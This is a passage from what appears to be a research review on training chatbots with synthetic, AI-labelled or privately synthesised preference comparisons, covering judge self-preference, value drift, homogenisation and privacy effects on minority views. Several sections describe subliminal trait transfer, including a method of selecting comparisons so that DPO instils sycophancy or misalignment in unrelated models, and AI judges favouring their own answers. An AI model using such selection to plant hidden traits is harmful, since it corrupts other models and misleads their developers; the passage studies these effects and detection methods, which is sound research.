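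Detailed scoring criteria don't solve the problem either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges applied rubrics to answers about health. One small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong bias. The bias was relatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

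Li and colleagues got their best result by correcting the judge's scores afterwards, using a separate set of comparisons to estimate its bias. This reduced the gap between GPT-4's two error rates from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Instructing the judge to be fair did not reduce the gap, which was 18.3 points.

Mixed panels can limit the effect of one judge's favouritism. Xu and colleagues reduced the preference for AI-written résumés by between 17% and 63%, either by telling the judge to ignore where a résumé came from or by adding smaller models and taking a majority vote. But Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge related to one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

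*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of AI judges to correct each member's verdicts. A small neural network adjusts a judge's verdict based on how closely each candidate answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt, bringing that judge's ranking of models closer to the panel's. Before the correction, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. Some of that improvement is automatic, since the method trains judges to agree. The rise in average correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81, is better evidence.

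Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reinforce a bias that most of the panel shares. If nine out of ten judges prefer answers that urge disclosure, the correction will push the tenth towards the same preference, even if only the tenth agrees with the man.

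## Does training on synthetic comparisons change a model's values?

A value shift is a change in the positions a model takes on value-laden questions, such as whether someone with HIV should tell a new partner. Synthetic comparisons can cause this shift because their prompts, candidate answers or labels may differ from the private records they replace.

Prompts determine which questions the training covers. If a developer replaces medical conversations with general instructions, the new data may contain nothing about disclosing HIV, and the model will answer such questions with whatever position it learned elsewhere. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from pairs of groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in proportions from 0% to 100%. The models moved strongly towards the majority's answers on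 reworded training questions, and less strongly in the same direction on questions left out of training.

The candidate answers limit which positions the model can learn. SFT teaches the model any advice in the preferred answer, and DPO can only make one of the two recorded answers more likely relative to the other.

Labels affect values directly only when the two answers take different positions. If both answers urge the man to tell his partner and one does so more kindly, the model can learn to be kinder but learns nothing new about disclosure. When the positions differ, an AI judge may reward something people don't care about. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that superficial features such as length correlated on average at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices.

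A judge may also favour some ways of living over others. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit. All three consistently favoured options motivated by exploration and growth over those motivated by kindness and connection. A judge with that leaning might prefer an answer that tells someone to take a job abroad over one that tells them to stay near an ill parent. The study compares the models with one another, so it doesn't show how much their preferences differ from those of the people who posted the dilemmas.

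### Tracking a model's positions through training

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on when values change. They rewrote 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries as questions and selected 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At regular points during training, the model answered each of the 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

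Averaging those probabilities gives the model's position on a topic, say 20% support, 70% neutral and 10% oppose. If support later rises to 35%, the drift is +15 percentage points. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same classification as GPT-4o for about 93% of a much larger sample.

They studied four models with three to eight billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. None had instruction training at the start.

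### SFT set most of the values

Bhatia and colleagues tuned each model on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, while a model wrote both the instructions and the answers in Alpaca. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 points. That share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Alpaca raised the same model's share of neutral answers by only 1 point and its share of supportive answers by 15.

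These changes resemble the training data. Among WildChat conversations related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples that the researchers examined, 62% were refusals to take a position and 38% were balanced discussions. Although real people wrote the WildChat prompts, a model trained on these conversations picked up GPT-3.5's reluctance to take a position.

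This comparison changes both the prompts and the answers, so it can't separate their effects. It also includes no dataset with human-written answers. But the refusals must have come from the answers, and refusals are a large part of what the model learned.

### Preference training on ordinary datasets

The researchers then continued training on UltraFeedback, the AI-labeled dataset, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO with no reference model and a fixed target margin between the two answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of supportive answers.

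| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Action on climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +5 | +11 | +20 |
| DPO | +7 | +2 | +1 |
| SimPO | +11 | +18 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these drifts minimal, which is reasonable for abortion under PPO. But the 27-point increase in support for climate action is large, given that the dataset was meant to improve general helpfulness. Nearly all of that increase came from a fall in neutral answers. DPO's 1-point increase in climate support is also misleading, because neutral answers fell by 10 points and opposition rose by 10.

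Training on Anthropic-HH, which has human labels, also left the model's positions on abortion close to those it had after SFT, with every method tested. The two datasets have different prompts and answers as well as different labels, so this isn't a fair test of human labels against AI ones. A fair test would train one model on people's labels and another on an AI judge's labels for the same pairs.

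The drifts were small because, in most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took almost the same position and differed mainly in length, tone or style. Even a perfectly accurate human label on such a pair contains very little information about values.

### When the two answers disagree

Bhatia and colleagues tested how preference labels affect a model when the answers differ. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained one copy of the model with the supportive answers labeled as preferred and the other with the labels reversed. The text was the same for both copies, so any difference between them came from the labels.

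The table gives results for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that took the position favoured in the labels.

| Topic | Position preferred in the labels | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
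| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Action on climate change | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Action on climate change | Oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |

With DPO, the model supported or opposed abortion in most of its answers, depending on which side was labeled as preferred. A judge that consistently prefers one side could therefore change a model's values substantially, provided the pairs contrast the two sides. On racism, however, labeling the supportive answers as preferred didn't increase support.

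Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO mainly amplifies positions the model already holds and shifts others only partway. Their immigration results fit that account, but labels against abortion and climate action produced larger changes than labels in favour. On climate, this may be because the model already supported action in at least 40% of its answers, which left less room for support to grow.

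The contrast between the methods is also less clear than it looks. The researchers trained with DPO at 20 times the learning rate they used for PPO and SimPO, which may explain some of DPO's larger effect. Models trained with PPO drifted further when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. For the same Llama model tuned on Alpaca, the paper lists a 37-point rise in opposition to immigration under PPO. It lists identical drifts for a Qwen model, so at least one set is probably a mistake. Even so, developers shouldn't count on PPO to keep a model's values fixed.

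Differences in learning rate and dataset size also complicate the comparison between SFT and preference training. SFT used twice the learning rate of DPO and 40 times that of the other two methods, and WildChat supplied about four times as many examples as UltraFeedback. The finding that SFT affects values more than preference training does therefore applies to common training recipes and might not hold for others. The pattern may extend beyond values, since Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar one for safety behaviour.

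### Why accurate private labels aren't enough

If SFT on machine-written answers sets most of a model's values, private labels alone can't preserve the original annotators' values, however accurate the labels are. This would apply to DPPrefSyn, which runs SFT on answers from its generator before DPO.

Suppose 95% of a generator's answers about HIV urge disclosure, and DPPrefSyn samples five answers to each prompt. If the answers are independent, the chance that all five urge disclosure is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Even if every private annotator wanted the chatbot to leave the decision to the user, and the labels recorded that perfectly, at least 77% of the preferred answers would urge disclosure. The model would learn that position in SFT. For those prompts, DPO would then compare two answers that both urge disclosure, so it couldn't correct the mistake.

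Preference training may not undo the generator's influence even when the pairs contain both positions. Liu and colleagues first used SFT to produce 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers to questions that divide the parties ranged from entirely Republican to 99% Democratic. They then trained each version again on different mixtures of Republican and Democratic answers. A second round of SFT brought all 11 to an even split when Democratic answers made up between 40% and 60% of the new data, but DPO on balanced data left each version close to where it had started. DPO brought a strongly partisan version to the middle only when a clear majority of comparisons favoured the other party.

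If annotators were evenly divided, their labels would therefore be accurate but would leave most of the earlier bias in place. To correct that bias with DPO, the developer would have to deliberately make the labels unrepresentative.

SFT can also exaggerate a generator's bias. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, models gave the majority's answers more often than those answers appeared in the training data. The exaggeration was weaker when the models reasoned before answering, but they still favoured the majority. A developer who wants to keep the annotators' values needs their judgement in the SFT answers as well as the labels, and could, for instance, have them write or edit some of the answers on contested subjects.

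### Traits hidden in the data

Removing synthetic answers that take an unwanted position may not remove every source of drift. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through text with no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used the same procedure:

1. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of numbers.
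2. They threw away any output that contained anything other than numbers in the right format.
3. They tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

When the animal was the wolf, the share of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with its default system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. This probably happens because the teacher's instruction slightly changes which numbers it generates. A student that starts from the same weights can reproduce that pattern through a similar internal change, which also affects its answers about animals. Researchers still disagree about the details.

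Transfer is strongest when the teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues thought a shared base model was essential for transfer through number lists, but later experiments found weak transfer between different models. Transfer also depends on the context. When Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt for the test, the share of answers mentioning wolves in that experiment fell to about 13%. They found no transfer with Llama 3.1.

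*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disproved an earlier conclusion that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. The study used a suitable learning rate for each kind of training. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time. A student that trained all its weights did so only 3% of the time, but acquired a strong preference after 500,000 lists. Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect as adding new examples.

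That is an awkward result for private synthesis, where extra synthetic data costs no privacy but may strengthen any hidden trait of the generator.

Liu and colleagues found a related effect with political and social opinions. They used versions of Llama-3.1-8B with known opinions as teachers for smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, which picked up those opinions even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Ordinary text can contain faint clues that number lists don't, so the cause may differ from that in the animal experiments. The risk for a developer is similar, because a generator might pass on its opinions through text about unrelated subjects such as tax forms or Python.

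### Traits carried by labels

A label has only one bit of information, but thousands of labels can follow a pattern. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an ordinary Qwen student write five number lists for each prompt. Another copy of Qwen, told to love cats, lions or pandas, acted as the judge. Its score for each list was

s = log P(list, with the instruction to love the animal) − log P(list, with a neutral instruction)

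If a list has a log-probability of −40 with the animal instruction and −42 without it, s is 2. The list with the highest s became the preferred answer and the one with the lowest the rejected answer. The researchers trained one student by DPO on these pairs and another with the labels swapped.

They then compared the two students on 50 multiple-choice questions about animals. The student with the normal labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the other student did on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas, which is close to chance. The student wrote all the lists itself, so it could have picked up the preference only from the judge's selection.

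An ordinary AI judge doesn't compute a score like this. When Magistrali and colleagues asked a judge, biased only by its instructions, which of two lists better reflected its preferences, the results were 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. If the preferences transferred at all, they moved in the wrong direction. Judges with the bias trained into their weights did better on lions and pandas but still failed on cats. The results for the prompted judge are reassuring for developers who use one, but the test was preliminary and used only one small model.

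A judge model can also pass on a trait through the scores it gives in reinforcement learning. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small Llama and Qwen models to write invented words or numbers, scoring each text by the log-probability the judge gave it. In 17 of 48 set-ups, they found a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's favourite animal. The effects were small, and a fairly typical one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family or was a larger model of the same family.

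Kim and Choi also tried judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Some Qwen students came to describe themselves as slightly ruder or harsher, although their training text contained only invented words or numbers. The choices implied by their answers changed by at most one percentage point, and in two of the 12 set-ups the student had moved away from the judge's preference by the end. These results are a further reason to choose a judge from a different model family.

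A different judge is less help if someone deliberately selects the comparisons. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the researchers took about 740,000 existing comparisons and used a one-billion-parameter model to score each of them by

w = s(preferred answer) − s(rejected answer)

where s now measures the effect of an instruction to be sycophantic or misaligned. They cut each answer to its first 20 words or word fragments, kept the 25,000 comparisons with the highest w after adjusting for length, and left the labels as they were. DPO on these pairs increased the chosen trait in all five models they tested, four of which were unrelated to the model that did the scoring. A random selection didn't have the same effect.

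A developer is unlikely to select data this way by accident, but the result shows that inspecting each comparison separately can miss a bias in the collection as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also offers a way to look for such a bias, by searching for a readable instruction that would make the data more probable. For almost every model, at least one search on the selected comparisons produced an instruction that revealed the trait.

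Holding a model close to its starting point doesn't prevent the transfer either. In DPO, a higher β strengthens the penalty for drifting. In similar experiments on selected comparisons, Feng, Springer and colleagues found that raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 made the hidden preference stronger.

### Learning from its own judgements

A model that labels its own answers can reinforce its existing positions without any outside bias. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version of this loop, in which a model's reward for an answer is the log-probability it already gives that answer. The earlier formula for the ideal model under a drift penalty shows what happens next. With r = log π, multiplying the current probability by e^(r/β) gives

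new probability ∝ π^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question about HIV and urges disclosure 60% of the time. With β = 1, each round squares the odds, so the share of answers that urge disclosure rises from 60% to 69%, 84% and 96% in three rounds. At β = 0.1, it reaches 99% after one round. This amplification may be useful in maths if the model's most likely answer is usually correct, but on a contested question it turns a mild leaning into a fixed position. A prompted judge's choices depend on more than how probable an answer is, so real training should be less predictable.

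Experiments suggest that runaway drift over repeated rounds of training depends on how the rounds are set up. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone or contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained new models on the previous models' output. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each round restarted from the original model, and the traits usually held steady or faded. With enough data, one trait lasted for 20 rounds without growing. When the models learned from free-form documents instead of chat answers, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs.

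The results with DPO were different. In each round, Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. When they also continued training from the latest model, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone generally grew, in some runs to an extreme, and the answers often also became shorter and more repetitive. Restarting each round from the original model prevented the growth with one exception, in which the trait stopped growing after the second round.

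In that experiment, the newer model's answer won automatically, without a judge comparing the answers. This is roughly what would happen if a judge always preferred its own latest style. A judge with a bias of a few percentage points would choose the newer answers much less consistently, so the traits would probably grow more slowly.

Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round with their animal-loving judge and found nearly the opposite pattern. The gap between students with normal and swapped labels grew by about 40% to 65% under SFT, but shrank under DPO for all three animals. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend. Their judge's bias also stayed the same throughout, whereas a model that judges its own answers changes after every round.

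## Do synthetic comparisons narrow the range of values a model learns?

Suppose people rate from 0 to 10 how firmly a chatbot should urge someone with HIV to tell a new partner. Half choose 2 and half choose 8. A model that always answers at level 5 matches the average exactly, but reflects none of the disagreement and gives nobody the answer they chose. This narrowing of the range of values is called homogenisation, and measures of average position can't detect it.

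Agreement rates can reward a narrower range of values. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer B, which recommends disclosure, and 40% prefer answer A, which leaves the decision to the person. A model that gives B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time will match a randomly chosen person's preference 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always gives B will match 60% of the time, so it scores higher.

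### How 60/40 becomes 100/0

Bradley–Terry training turns the 60/40 split into a reward gap of ln(60/40) = 0.41 in favour of B. By the earlier formula for the ideal model under a drift penalty, a model that initially gave the two answers equally often will favour B by odds of (60/40)^(1/β) after training.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | How often the optimised model gives answer B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
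| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% |
| No penalty | 100% |

At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the minority's answer has almost disappeared. Real training usually stops short of the ideal solution, so the collapse may be less complete. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats alignment as a kind of voting, describes the same problem, in which strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large change in what the model writes.

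Human labels cause this collapse too, but a one-sided AI judge makes it worse because its labels are split 100/0 before optimisation begins. Developers can make human labels equally one-sided by collecting several for each pair and keeping only the majority's choice, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues say many prominent projects do on purpose.

A single reward can also favour an answer that few people like best. Suppose answers A and B take opposite sides, and answer C sets out the arguments for both. Of 100 people, 45 rank B first and A last, 45 rank A first and B last, and 10 rank C first, with half of them preferring A to B. C then beats each rival by 55 to 45, while A and B tie. Bradley–Terry training gives C a reward 0.20 higher than the others, and at β = 0.1 a model that initially gave the three answers equally often would give C 79% of the time. With unlimited data and no restrictions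 on the scores, this training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. That favours answers that most people find acceptable, which may be sensible for HIV disclosure but tends to produce bland writing elsewhere. The ranking can also depend on how many near-copies of each answer the generator writes.

### How much people differ, and how little models do

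People want different things from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's written instructions for an ideal model. Nearly half (49%) asked for truthfulness, while each other value was requested by fewer than a quarter. Those who asked for truthfulness variously meant answers with sources, expert opinion or a willingness to state unpopular views. People also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. A man with HIV, for example, might want a chatbot to leave decisions to him unless he asks for its opinion, and a choice between two responses can't record that.

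*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models on a much larger scale. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends of a scale of values and a balanced position between them.

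Most of the prompts used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion, family and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. A choice at the secular-rational or self-expression end scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a choice at the other end 0. A person's position on each scale was the average of their scores.

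The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one that people had seen and decided which expressed more of a given value. It matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 84% of the time for the traditional scale and 88% to 91% for the survival scale, depending on the language. In English, all the models' scores fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression corner and matched only 41% of human preference scores.

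To get the 41%, Zhang, Milli and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore measures how much of the human range the models cover, not how many people like the models' answers. People chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% for random choice. The main analysis excludes those choices because Llama's answers usually leaned towards one end of the scale, which gave that end two of the four options. When those choices were included, people's scores moved towards self-expression but still spread evenly between traditional and secular values.

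Leaving those choices out also makes each person's score less reliable. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two scales. If an American chose the Llama answer for 61% of those, only five or six choices remained, or roughly three per scale. Someone who picked three of the remaining answers at random would score one third or lower 37% of the time. Some of the spread among people is therefore due to chance, whereas each model's score is an average over every prompt. The models' narrowness is well established, but the 41% figure probably overstates the gap.

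Most of the disagreement was within countries, and the five national distributions looked much alike. Giving each country its own model would therefore do little to restore the missing range of values on everyday questions.

### Answers that nobody wrote

Annotators can choose an answer that expresses traditional values only if they are offered one. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and survival values in only 30%. If someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, a religious annotator may want an answer that mentions the comfort of faith. But if all four answers are secular, the label will record only which secular answer the annotator preferred.

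Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, didn't reliably help. Asking a single model for all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," did help. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither. The models could already write such answers but seldom did by default. The researchers call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

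They then tested whether the wider choice of answers affects training. Using prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and other topics, they compared three sets of candidate answers: separate samples from one Llama model, the original answers from 21 different models, and deliberately varied answers from one Llama model. GPT-4o labelled each set according to one chosen value, and the researchers trained models on the results with SFT, DPO and another reinforcement learning method. Models trained on either of the first two sets expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, compared with roughly 70% to 90% of the time for models trained on the varied answers. GPT-4o also scored the results, so its biases may have affected the exact percentages, but it judged all three sets the same way.

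The poor result from 21 models suggests that using answers from several companies' models adds little variety in values. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of variety in creative writing. The study collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests, and different models often produced the same ideas and sometimes the same sentences. Two models gave an identical motto for a page about wealth and self-help.

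That evidence is weaker than it first appeared. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers to the same prompt will resemble each other even when their ideas differ. On the original study's similarity measure, 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas exceeded the threshold for convergence. Pairs from the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but nobody collected human answers for comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, and the rest included many less common images. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which agrees with the results on values.

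Private synthesis could use more varied candidates without using any privacy budget, because the candidates are answers to public prompts. DPPrefSyn currently samples its five answers separately. With real annotators, however, varied candidates can expose more about the person choosing. Picking between a religious answer and a secular one may reveal an annotator's faith, while picking between two similar secular answers reveals little. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used varied candidates to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. The median annotator contributed 67 comparisons, and 44% of the comparisons include a written explanation. This makes the dataset excellent for studying disagreement, but also a detailed record of individual people's values.

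### Do AI labellers recognise disagreement?

Once the candidate answers differ, the labeller has to reflect how people would disagree about them. Infinity-Chat, the dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind*, can be used to test this because 25 people judged each item. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected ratings of 15 answers and comparisons of 10 pairs. They then checked how well the average human judgement correlated with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The correlations were substantially lower for answers that people disagreed about and for answers of similar average quality.

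Part of that fall is unavoidable. If the public is evenly divided between two answers, a sample of 25 people will split 15 to 10 or more unevenly 42% of the time, and even a perfect judge can't predict which side will come out ahead. It is more worrying that reward models give clearly different scores to answers that people rate equally on average. Reinforcement learning will then favour one of those answers even though people don't prefer it overall.

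*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) shows that an AI judge's apparent accuracy depends on how much the human labellers agree with each other. Five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed about a quarter of the time. On a yes-or-no version of the task, the judge's agreement with the most common human label was 0.93 when the five were unanimous and 0.76 when only two had chosen that label. On a graded scale, the judge's agreement fell from 0.63 to 0.34. A developer who tests a judge on clear cases will therefore overestimate how well it represents people on contested ones.

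The judge's errors may also favour particular groups. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares AI labels for content moderation with those of ten demographic groups. On three of the datasets used to profile the models, the AI labels were consistently closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. On a fourth dataset, the closest group varied by model.

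Keeping people's disagreement in the data can change what a model learns. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers on gender-related subjects. Ratings of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases, counting differences of as little as one point on a five-point scale. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating also gave the model roughly three times as many examples, which may explain some of the improvement. The researchers measured toxicity, so the result doesn't show that the model expressed a wider range of values.

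### Asking a model to play different people

A developer might try to recreate disagreement by giving an AI judge different personas, such as a young Catholic woman or a retired engineer, and collecting a label from each. This would avoid asking real people, but it works only if the labels match those that people in each group would give.

*CommunityBench* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks that included identifying a community's preferences and predicting their distribution, and found that the models had limited ability to represent particular communities. The results of *Beyond Demographics* suggest that demographic descriptions also leave out most of what makes annotators differ. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement on toxicity within each political, ethnic or gender group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

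Personas can therefore produce a plausible amount of disagreement in the wrong places. Suppose 75% of religious people and 45% of non-religious people prefer the answer that urges disclosure, and the two groups are the same size. Overall, 60% prefer it. If each persona gives its group's most common choice, every religious persona picks that answer and every non-religious persona picks the other. The panel splits 50/50, which looks reasonably close to 60/40, but the disagreement within each group has disappeared and a moderate difference between the groups has become a total one. A proper test has to compare the full spread of answers. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) sets up such a test by comparing personas with the distribution of real groups' ratings of how intimate or offensive a text is.

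### Keeping more than one reward model

If a developer fits one reward model and optimises one chatbot against it, the chatbot will lose the range of values in the labels, even if the labels are perfectly representative. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a small set of weighted reward models that disagree as often as people do. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer it too. The developer tunes a separate chatbot on each reward model and can then show users several answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick a chatbot at random in proportion to its weight.

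The method requires data on how people divided on each pair, but not on who gave which label, which is good for privacy. About 100 people are enough to estimate a split with a typical error of five percentage points. Adding noise for privacy raises that number. If each person's phone randomly flips their label at ε = 1, the same precision takes about 470 people. An AI judge that returns one verdict can't supply the split.

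DPPrefSyn keeps several reward models too, but uses them to label a single dataset for a single chatbot, so their disagreement can be lost in the next stage. When Gao and Yang trained with PPO, they averaged the reward models' scores, which removed the disagreement even earlier.

### Does privacy itself favour the majority?

Randomly flipping labels treats every opinion alike, but it leaves less usable evidence about small groups. Suppose ten people mention a violent former partner in their prompts, and all ten choose the answer that lets them decide whether to disclose this. At ε = 1, there is a 10% chance that no more than five of the ten reported labels will favour that answer. At ε = 0.5, the chance is 31%. With so little evidence about these people, a model will probably apply what it learned from everyone else and urge them to disclose. If there were a thousand of them, the preference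 would almost certainly survive at either setting.

The cap that DP-SGD puts on each comparison's pull can favour the majority directly. In the earlier 60/40 split, if the model gives B a probability of p, each label for B pulls with strength 1 − p and each label for A with strength p. The pulls balance when 0.6(1 − p) = 0.4p, at p = 0.6. Capping every pull at 0.3 weakens the minority's labels more, because the model gives them a lower probability and they therefore pull harder. The balance moves to 0.6(1 − p) = 0.4 × 0.3, which gives p = 0.8, so the model learns an 80/20 split even before the developer adds any noise. Cho and Sun's private reward model avoids this because its cap is high enough never to reduce a pull.

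Researchers first measured these effects on images. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), a model trained with DP-SGD on handwritten digits couldn't learn to recognise the digit 8 from only 50 examples at any ε below 10. In an experiment from *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), private training lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and by 68 on the underrepresented one. But on two datasets about people, the smaller group didn't always lose more accuracy.

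Later results are also mixed. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) reports that the gap between groups doesn't grow steadily as privacy gets stricter, and that a lower cap can delay the gap because it needs less noise. That benefit has to be weighed against the distortion in the 60/40 example. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports that private training reduced stereotyping as measured by sentence probabilities, but not consistently in text the models wrote. None of these experiments measured minority preferences in a chatbot tuned on comparisons, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

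The closest evidence on synthetic text is about factual knowledge. *ContinuousBench* (2026) tested how well models answered questions about a collection of documents after training on synthetic versions of it. Models learned the facts well from ordinary synthetic text but learned much less from private synthetic text, even at the very loose privacy budgets of 10 and 100. Rare words such as names produce large updates, which the cap on update size shrinks. An unusual moral view that appears in only a few records could disappear in the same way, and the synthetic text might still look realistic overall.

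Some privacy methods favor the majority's answer by design. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained models on 94 questions from the World Values Survey. They first reduced the group's answers to each question to a single label. One version, the exponential mechanism, drew that label at random, giving an answer chosen by n people a probability proportional to e^(εn/2). If 600 people choose one answer and 400 another, then even at the strict privacy budget of ε = 0.1 the majority's answer is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to become the label. The method protects individuals well because one person's answer hardly affects the outcome, but for the same reason 400 people's answers hardly affect it either. Qi and colleagues measured success by how closely a model predicted the group label, so a model could get a perfect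 score without representing any disagreement.

DPPrefSyn has a similar weakness because it drops small clusters. Even without noise, it could completely lose a distinctive set of preferences that underlies one comparison in ten.

People with unusual views may also get less privacy protection in practice. *Position: Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data* (2026) argues that people with rare combinations of attributes are the hardest to model accurately and the easiest to re-identify. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier attacks, which average over randomly chosen records, systematically underestimate how much synthetic text reveals about membership of particular subgroups. Differential privacy still limits the leak for everyone, but under a loose privacy budget that limit may be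 far above the average leak an audit reports.

*Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) acknowledges that reducing the influence of unusual records would better protect the people in those records but make the data less representative of them. It recommends reporting how useful the data is for each subgroup alongside the privacy results. For preference data, that would mean recording which annotators are religious, have HIV, or hold a minority view, which is the information the developer was trying not to collect.

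## Can a small set of human comparisons correct the AI's bias?

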